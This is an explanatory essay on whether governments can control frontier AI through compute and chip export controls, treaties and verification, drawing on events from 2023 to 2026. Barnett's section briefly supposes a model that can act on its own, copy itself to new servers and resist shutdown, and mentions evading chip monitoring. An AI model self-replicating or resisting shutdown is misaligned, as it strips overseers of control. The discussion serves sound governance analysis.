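# Can advanced AI be governed? What the events of 2023 to 2026 show

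## What it means to govern advanced AI, and which events test it

AI governance is the body of laws, norms, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. It ranges from a hospital's rules on diagnostic software to talks between nuclear powers. The contested part concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time. They can write, program and analyse data. A small number of companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips these companies need. Governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023, and the European Union and several American states have passed laws aimed at the developers.

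People who look at this record disagree about whether it shows that governments can govern advanced AI. Some think they can, because advanced AI depends on scarce hardware and a handful of firms. Others think they cannot, because a finished model is as easy to copy as any other file. A third group thinks partial control is possible for now but will be lost unless governments act. Much of the disagreement is about what "can" means.

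### Capacity and will

Governability is the degree to which governments can steer, limit or stop the development and use of a technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against expecting absolute control over all AI development and aims only to govern the frontier. Even limited aims can be hard to achieve. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state that only wants to slow AI development, or require certain safety techniques, still has to know who is training which systems. Knowing this takes most of the machinery that a complete halt would need, unless the state accepts much less certainty.

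Whether advanced AI can be governed depends on capacity and will. Capacity is whether a control would work if governments seriously applied it, and will is whether governments adopt the control and keep it despite its drawbacks and opponents.

The will to enforce a rule can fail even when the capacity is there, and vice versa. A teacher gives the same exam to one class before lunch and another after. The teacher forbids the first class to talk about the questions and punishes anyone who does, but the second class still knows them by the afternoon. The teacher has the will to enforce the rule but not the capacity. In another case, a town has a working speed camera outside its school and the legal power to fine drivers. Drivers complain, an election is coming, and the council switches the camera off. The council can still enforce the speed limit but is no longer willing to.

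Writers on AI often express this distinction as a conditional. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that society can probably monitor and restrict the computing behind AI, "should it choose to do so". Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they came to think the risks unacceptable. Factors that might stop governments from trying, such as economic dependence on AI, company lobbying and a refusal to admit foreign inspectors, are treated separately as matters of political feasibility.

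In practice, technical and political problems affect each other. If rival states do not trust the monitoring devices on each other's chips, one fallback that Barnett describes is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. That would work, but it would also end the income from running existing models, so the technical weakness would make an agreement harder to accept politically.

Governments also sometimes adopt rules and then do not carry them out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements in the United States. Some of the others may have been implemented too, and the figure does not separate agencies that could not comply from agencies that never tried. Where nobody tried, the failure is one of will rather than capacity, because capacity concerns only what happens when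 a government seriously tries to apply a control.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers train frontier models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Only a few factories make the best ones, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of specialised memory and circuit-printing machines. A government can intervene by requiring licences to export the chips or the equipment for making them. The United States began doing both on 7 October 2022 and updated the rules a year later.

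The chips go into data centres. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public directory, describes one in Inner Mongolia with computing capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 170 megawatts of power for the computers, and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI works out such figures partly from satellite images, so a site of this size is hard to hide, but smaller ones are easier to conceal. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July 2026 count of a little over 60 very large sites, working or under construction, with capacity equal to roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. A large share of computing is therefore concentrated at a few sites, but nearly three quarters of the total is elsewhere.

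The company that uses AI chips may not own them. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. A government can therefore impose duties on the owner as well as the user, such as requiring the owner to check who its customers are. Separate ownership also lets a company rent chips abroad that it is not allowed to import. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, gave this as the reason for its chip rule of November 2026.

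Compute means computing power, and regulators mostly measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for a training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 with 405 billion adjustable values, after training it on about 15.6 trillion word fragments, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

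In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the American government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed for ninety days, one chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so reaching the threshold in that time takes about 32,000 chips. The Inner Mongolian site could in theory reach it in five weeks, if all its chips worked as one machine.

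A model is a network of simple units, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The first stage, pre-training, runs vast amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts. Post-training then prepares the model for use, with far less compute and more human labour. Developers show it good answers, reward it for correct ones and train it to refuse dangerous requests.

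A government can intervene before a training run, by requiring notice or a licence, or afterwards, by demanding the results of safety tests. It has less control over the other ingredients, because data and algorithms spread as files and published papers, and researchers can move to another country.

### How it spreads

When training ends, the company has a file of weights. Barnett notes that for the largest openly available models this file is about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can then run it.

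Most people use frontier models as a hosted service. The weights stay on machines the company controls, and customers send requests through a chat page or from their own software. The company can filter requests and answers, cut off a customer, or change the model for everyone at once. A government can therefore hold the company responsible. It can require the company to test models before launch and report serious incidents, and can order changes to the service.

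An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. ("Open source" is a stricter term, since many developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.) Researchers and small firms benefit greatly because they can adapt a model they could never have afforded to train, and keep sensitive data on their own computers. But nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but does little about people who already have a copy. Those people can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models altered for this purpose. A government therefore has its best chance to control a model before the weights are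 published. Afterwards it can still act against hosting sites, businesses that offer the model as a service, and individual users it finds.

Weights can also leave a company through theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Distillation spreads a model's abilities without transferring its weights. A developer collects the outputs of a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. Even a closed model can serve as a teacher, with or without its owner's consent, because a hosted service gives customers its outputs. Some researchers have fine-tuned capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because the student needs a teacher to imitate, distillation helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier. A government could require hosted services to watch for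 customers who collect outputs in bulk, although these customers may look much like ordinary heavy users.

### The events, November 2023 to November 2026

The enforcement date below for the EU AI Act is the date as it stood in February 2026, taken from BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the assessment of that name. For the last entry, BIS dated its announcement 15 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, the bureau filed the text on the 16th and the rule took effect on the 19th.

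- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park; 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration.
- 21–22 May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies sign voluntary safety commitments.
- 23 July 2024: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier models.
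- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips.
- 20 January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the third summit; the United States and Britain do not sign its declaration.
- April 2025: The United States requires licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
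- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 2025: Nvidia says the US government will license H20 sales to China again.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- 5 August 2025: OpenAI publishes the weights of two gpt-oss models.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
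- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, on frontier models.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are due to begin.
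- 19 November 2026: A US rule takes effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

### Why these events make useful tests

People had publicly predicted how events like these would go before most of them happened. In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit and before almost everything else on the list, Sastry and colleagues called control of compute feasible. They also noted that some commentators expected the opposite, fearing that export controls would lead China to build its own chip industry sooner, while others replied that China would build one anyway.

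Later forecasts are more exact. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that Huawei could multiply its output of AI chips a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Both forecasts are useful because they could turn out to be clearly wrong.

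*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a looser test, the "Governance Tractability Test". Under it, governance is working if audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and failing if harm grows faster than oversight. The principle is sensible, but the paper gives no measure of harm or oversight, so two people could look at the same year and reach opposite conclusions about whether governance was working.

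The other reason is that somebody stood to lose from most of these decisions. A government gives up almost nothing by signing a statement of principle, so signing one is weak evidence of its will. On chip exports, by contrast, Washington had to give up either sales or part of its lead. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Diffusion Rule drew protests from industry and from American allies before BIS abandoned it. Under the rule of November 2026, Morrison Foerster notes, data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

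## The case that advanced AI can be governed

Most arguments that governments can govern advanced AI build on a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which proposes that they do so through chips. Chips are physical objects that few factories can make. Data and algorithms are too easy to copy for governments to control, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do to control researchers.

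This works only if developers need ever more chips. They seem to, because extra compute has reliably made models more capable. A basic measure of a model's error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern known as scaling laws. From 2010 to 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, or grew about fourfold each year. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, or grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year at most. Developers made up the difference, roughly a factor of three a year, mainly by buying more chips. A company that cannot do the same should drop out of the leading group.

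### Four properties of chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on civilian control of military AI, still cites the same four reasons.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size and electricity use. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A regulator could find such sites from satellite images, building permits and power contracts. Sastry and colleagues admit that an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing, so the regulator would also need the owner to report large training runs.

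Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop other people using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Information is harder to restrict, as the American government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to limit access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. With chips, a government can refuse an export licence, or require cloud companies to identify their customers and turn some away. But owning a data centre does not always bring full control of it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that a government may think its system is independent while critical functions still rely on a vendor's software or digital keys. This dependence is a weakness for the buyer, but it gives the vendor's government another way to exclude a user.

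Compute is quantifiable because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. A law can therefore set a threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, and exempt everyone below it. Sastry and colleagues also suggest building a limit into the hardware. Chips would exchange data at full speed within a fixed group and very slowly outside it, which would stop people linking thousands of them for training but would not affect gamers. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train. A specialised biology model trained with that much compute could be dangerous and still fall far below a general threshold.

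The supply chain is the most striking of the four. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor cannot appear quickly. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia designs over 90 percent of data-centre GPUs. Stages like these are chokepoints, and a government that controls one controls much of what comes after it. They would also make it practical to run an international registry of AI chips, in which manufacturers and resellers report every transfer and auditors look for missing chips. The registry would cover only a tiny share of all chips, since about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres.

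Sastry and colleagues accept that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. But they argue that if more compute keeps producing better models, the strongest models at any time will still come from the few developers with the largest clusters.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Governments already track uranium around the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and checks records of who holds what material. Enrichment plants turn processed uranium into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, into material for bombs. Enrichment gets special attention because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could make enough material for one weapon. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The number of chips in a cluster similarly limits how quickly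 it can complete a training run of a given size.

Chips look easier to control than nuclear-related goods in one respect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer.

AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons in two respects. First, uranium's radioactivity helps customs officers detect it and inspectors verify what a state has declared, but chips emit no radiation. Second, people can copy a trained model's weights. A group that downloads them can skip the expensive training, whereas one that steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need strong security for weights and should act before dangerous ones become widely available.

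*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because nuclear history also shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was more successful, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think it became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If they are right, a workable inspection system will not produce an agreement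 unless both sides want one.

### Few companies to regulate

The second part of the optimistic case is that training advanced AI is expensive. At the rental prices Sastry and colleagues used, a training run the size of GPT-4's cost about $100 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about five times as much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a February 2026 analysis by Epoch AI titled "Compute Accounts for the Majority of Expenses of AI Companies".

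Extrapolating the trend to 2030, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a frontier training run could by then take 2 × 10²⁹ operations and 5 gigawatts of power, after total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No university, start-up or open-source group could raise that much. Governments could therefore concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, each of which trains a frontier model only once or twice a year. Regulators could begin by requiring notice of each run, later ask for a risk assessment, and eventually require approval in advance. A company that refused to comply would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

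With so few companies, a government can deal with most of them at once. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six major American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI in October 2026. But very large companies are also good at influencing their regulators, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of their own proposals.

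Belfield also says the argument would lose most of its force if extra compute stopped producing better models, algorithms became much more efficient, or developers learned to spread one training run over many small sites.

### The institutions on offer

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to set safeguards and check that countries follow them. Only countries the agency had certified could import advanced chips, so states would have a strong reason to join.

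*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of what Llama 3.1 took, and require approval for any run above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make the compute limits useless.

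Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they say the political will does not exist. They are optimistic about control even though they fear that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

Neither government would take the other's word for what its data centres were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check:

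- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

States could start on the last three with little preparation. The first three will probably remain evadable until engineers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection of data centres can often compensate for this weakness. That makes verification depend less on new technology and more on whether governments will let foreign inspectors in.

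A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that distillation can keep a capable model below the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting regulators quickly lower the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. This handles gradual progress in training better than it handles distillation, because most of the compute behind a distilled model was used to train another developer's model.

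Monitoring also has to be worth what it costs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which two rivals can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each rival gains from cooperating. In the model, this condition becomes harder to meet as compute grows.

### What the verdict predicts

If this case is right, certain things should happen when governments apply controls seriously. The dates and cut-off points below are rough, but they make it possible to show that the verdict is wrong.

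A country that cannot buy the best chips should fall further behind. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already had, so the effect should build slowly. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With the controls in force, that gap should be clearly longer by the end of 2027. If it stayed the same or shrank, that would count against the case that advanced AI can be governed, especially if the Chinese models were trained on domestic or older chips. If they were trained on chips that Washington had decided to sell, the problem would be a lack of political will.

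The chokepoints in the chip supply should also hold. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei to make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2027. If Chinese factories matched Nvidia's output by then, export controls would have lost their main effect, and the case that advanced AI can be governed would be much weaker.

Evasion should stay small, because smugglers can move only a few hundred chips at a time and a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ninety days takes about 32,000. The verdict would be weaker if smuggled chips supplied a large share of a restricted country's AI computing power, say a quarter, or if someone discovered a frontier-scale data centre that foreign governments had missed. Renting chips abroad where the rules allow it is a loophole rather than evasion, and a government can close it by changing the rules.

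If advanced AI can be governed, the few companies that frontier laws cover should be expected to obey them. This can be tested with the duties that took effect under the EU AI Act in August 2025 and under California's SB 53 in January 2026. It would be evidence against the prediction if a leading developer openly ignored a duty in force and paid no significant penalty, or moved its training elsewhere to escape the duty. Obedience is stronger evidence when the duty is expensive. If legislators repeal or postpone a law before it applies, they show a lack of will, and it remains unknown whether companies would have obeyed.

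Finally, rival states should accept limits once they see the danger. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join their agreement when they understand the risks better, and Baker and colleagues point to the history of arms control, in which even enemies cooperated when they shared extreme risks. There are some early signs of cooperation between the United States and China, though none of the steps so far limits chips or training runs. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold talks on superintelligence (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to open a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). President Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported, but in November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge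 of military AI, although neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

This last prediction is the hardest to disprove, because its defenders can always say that governments have not yet understood the danger. A fair test needs independent evidence that they have, such as official statements from Washington and Beijing or a serious accident. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, six years after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If six years pass after a comparable shock and neither government has accepted a limit that the other can check, the prediction will have failed.

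## The case that it cannot, and the case that control will expire

People who doubt that governments can control advanced AI mostly accept that chips are scarce and that few companies can train the largest models. They think this scarcity only helps governments control who builds a frontier model first. In their view, the harm comes from finished models and the knowledge of how to make more of them, both of which spread like software.

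### Why restriction might fail

Many organisations publish the code, data and methods behind their models, and the cost of repeating their work falls quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Chips became cheaper, and algorithms improved even faster, halving the operations needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these changes cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If the same rate held for language models, a $100 million training run like GPT-4's would cost about $170,000 five years later.

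Pilz and colleagues express this as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. As both functions improve, more people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect). The same money also buys more performance than before, so the biggest spenders stay ahead (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues concluded in 2023 that oversight of large developers would help with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

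The pessimistic case rests on the access effect. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that restricting development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Legal thresholds on training compute also miss much of what happens after the main training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole, because compute used to run the model doesn't count towards the threshold. A regulator could try to identify powerful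 models by the compute they use while running, but better algorithms would lower that figure too. Even Sastry and colleagues, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, wrote that each year's progress leaves AI "somewhat less governable".

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on points like these. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Governments could watch data centres, but as training gets cheaper they would have to watch more and smaller ones, and the surveillance would become more intrusive and less effective. Nonproliferation also makes society fragile. If most products depend on a few models, one flaw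 affects them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if the weights leak, a country that relied on keeping them secret has no other defence.

A follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such bottleneck. Supporters of compute governance would answer that chips are the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan do not object much to chip export controls, which they call a "modest intervention", but they think such controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public, because open-weight models and hosted services are at most a few months behind the frontier.

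Two parts of this case are weaker than the rest. First, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state. Any rich country can find $100 million, but few could match the hundreds of billions in total investment that Belfield expects by 2030. Second, some of the spread they describe happens because companies choose to publish weights and governments let them. They reply that stopping it would take licences for each release, limits on hosted services and some control over what researchers may share, with no obvious place to stop. This is an argument that control would be too burdensome, and it leaves open whether a government willing to accept those measures would succeed.

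They cite the American attempt to control encryption as a warning. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes it in more detail. For about two decades the United States classified strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Then businesses came to need encryption for banking and online sales, a 1996 National Academies report found that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and within a few years the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The restrictions had probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users, the ones the security agencies may have worried about most, got it anyway. American software companies lost sales to foreign ones, and the weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Anyone with an ordinary computer could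 run encryption software, so the comparison fits a small open-weight model after release much better than a frontier model before training. Vermeer accordingly thinks that nuclear-style governance might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor.

Competition gives governments another reason to hold back, because the first to restrict AI may lose business. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way round their safeguards. Anthropic shut off access to both, Techdirt reported. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but competitors had already noticed. According to Lawfare (2026), the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The episode showed that the government could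 get a hosted frontier model switched off, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington could not restrict.

Paul Triolo makes a similar argument about China in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He says American chip controls have cost the semiconductor industry hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on critical minerals, and blocked international safety agreements that cannot work without China. The last claim now looks somewhat too strong, since the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on superintelligence while chip controls remained. Narayanan and Kapoor, who set military AI aside, doubt that countries will race to the bottom on safety, at least where the risk is ordinary accidents. They argue that a country that uses unsafe AI mostly harms its own people, and they point out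 that nuclear power did not set off a race as nuclear weapons did.

They think governments should build resilience, by which they mean preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rather improve email filters and browser security than try to build a model that nobody can misuse. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also support ordinary regulation, including transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They are pessimistic about restricting who can have AI but much more hopeful about governing how people use it.

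Resilience is hard too, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for doing these things well. They also accept that releasing more open models, one way to increase resilience, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

### How control could expire

An article in Just Security (2026) takes the middle position that export controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open weights. The time-limited verdict starts from the same idea and raises the questions of how governments should use that time and what would end it.

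Barnett gives the most systematic answer, identifying 15 developments that could stop governments from carrying out a plan like the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, which would limit training, chips and research. Barnett also grades how hard each development would be to undo.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers subvert the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new production | |
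| Training thresholds | | Developers spread training over many sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer running times replace training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can act on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter cheating | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | |

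All five developments in the last column are technical. People cannot unlearn a better algorithm, and nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Political failures look less permanent, since a new government can accept inspections that an old one refused. A government could therefore regain the will to control AI after it had lost the ability to do so. The grades are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern would hold even with considerable disagreement about individual entries.

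Hardware is hard to control because chips already sold are difficult to find. Smuggled chips leave no sales records. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and few would want a rival's inspectors in their military data centres. Even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for one large secret training run. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track because so few factories make them.

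Training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large clusters. Developers could split one run across many sites, each too small for anyone to monitor. Regulators might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though a skilled group could perhaps disguise its traffic. Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The estimates Barnett cites for this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would drop below the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about four years at the slow rate, or just over one at the fast rate. Governments could slow this by restricting research. Relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so outsiders might notice if a secret programme hired them, but that advantage would disappear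 if AI systems could do the research themselves.

The group about dangerous models covers any model that could cause a catastrophe, help to build one that could, or do either after modification. Deleting such a model would not restore the earlier position. Training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves earlier versions. A developer could also keep a secret copy much more easily than an outside thief could steal one. An honest state could delete every copy and still have no way to convince its rivals that it had. If the weights became public, the problem would be far worse. For a model that could also copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, Barnett cites a RAND report that considers trying to shut down the global internet, though even this might not work.

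This is why Barnett would rather prevent the training of dangerous models than control who runs them. The draft treaty lets people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites, and a cluster that size would take years to reach the treaty's training limit. But each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen can hold about 1.3 terabytes, enough to load the one-terabyte weights of the largest open models and run them immediately. To control who runs models, a government would have to find clusters of this size everywhere and then distinguish forbidden uses from the ordinary work the same chips do. Running models would be easier to control if a model became dangerous only when run with enormous amounts of compute on a problem, because only large, visible clusters could run it that way.

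A war between the United States and China would be the worst of the political developments, since it would end the talks and increase the pressure to build more powerful systems. But Barnett also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early. New chips would have to report their location to work, small buyers would rent computing power instead of owning chips, and developers would have to report their models' capabilities and any incidents. Barnett considers the burden relatively small. That seems right for incident reports but less so for the rules on chips, which Narayanan and Kapoor would probably count as precautions that need strong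 justification. The advice to act now is also uncomfortable because it can never turn out to be wrong. Nobody can see the deadline, so any year might be the last good one to act.

### Using the time before abilities spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner agrees that control weakens with time but would use the time differently. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to track chips, guard weights and build in safeguards to stop the spread of AI that terrorists could misuse.

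Her main point is that policies can target either the frontier, meaning whatever model is best at the time, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Training a frontier model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can hope to keep track of the few developers who do it, but achieving a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but in the end they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

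The optimistic case is mostly about frontier AI, while the pessimistic case is mostly about any fixed level of ability, so both can sound right. Toner, who accepts both, thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement but a much more realistic way to limit how many players can build the largest clusters.

For fixed abilities, she proposes treating the time between an ability's first appearance in a model and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, companies and governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the operators of critical infrastructure, use the best models for cyberdefence, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and build vaccine capacity. Governments can also lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or forecasting it sooner. So Toner supports some restriction,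 as long as its purpose is delay.

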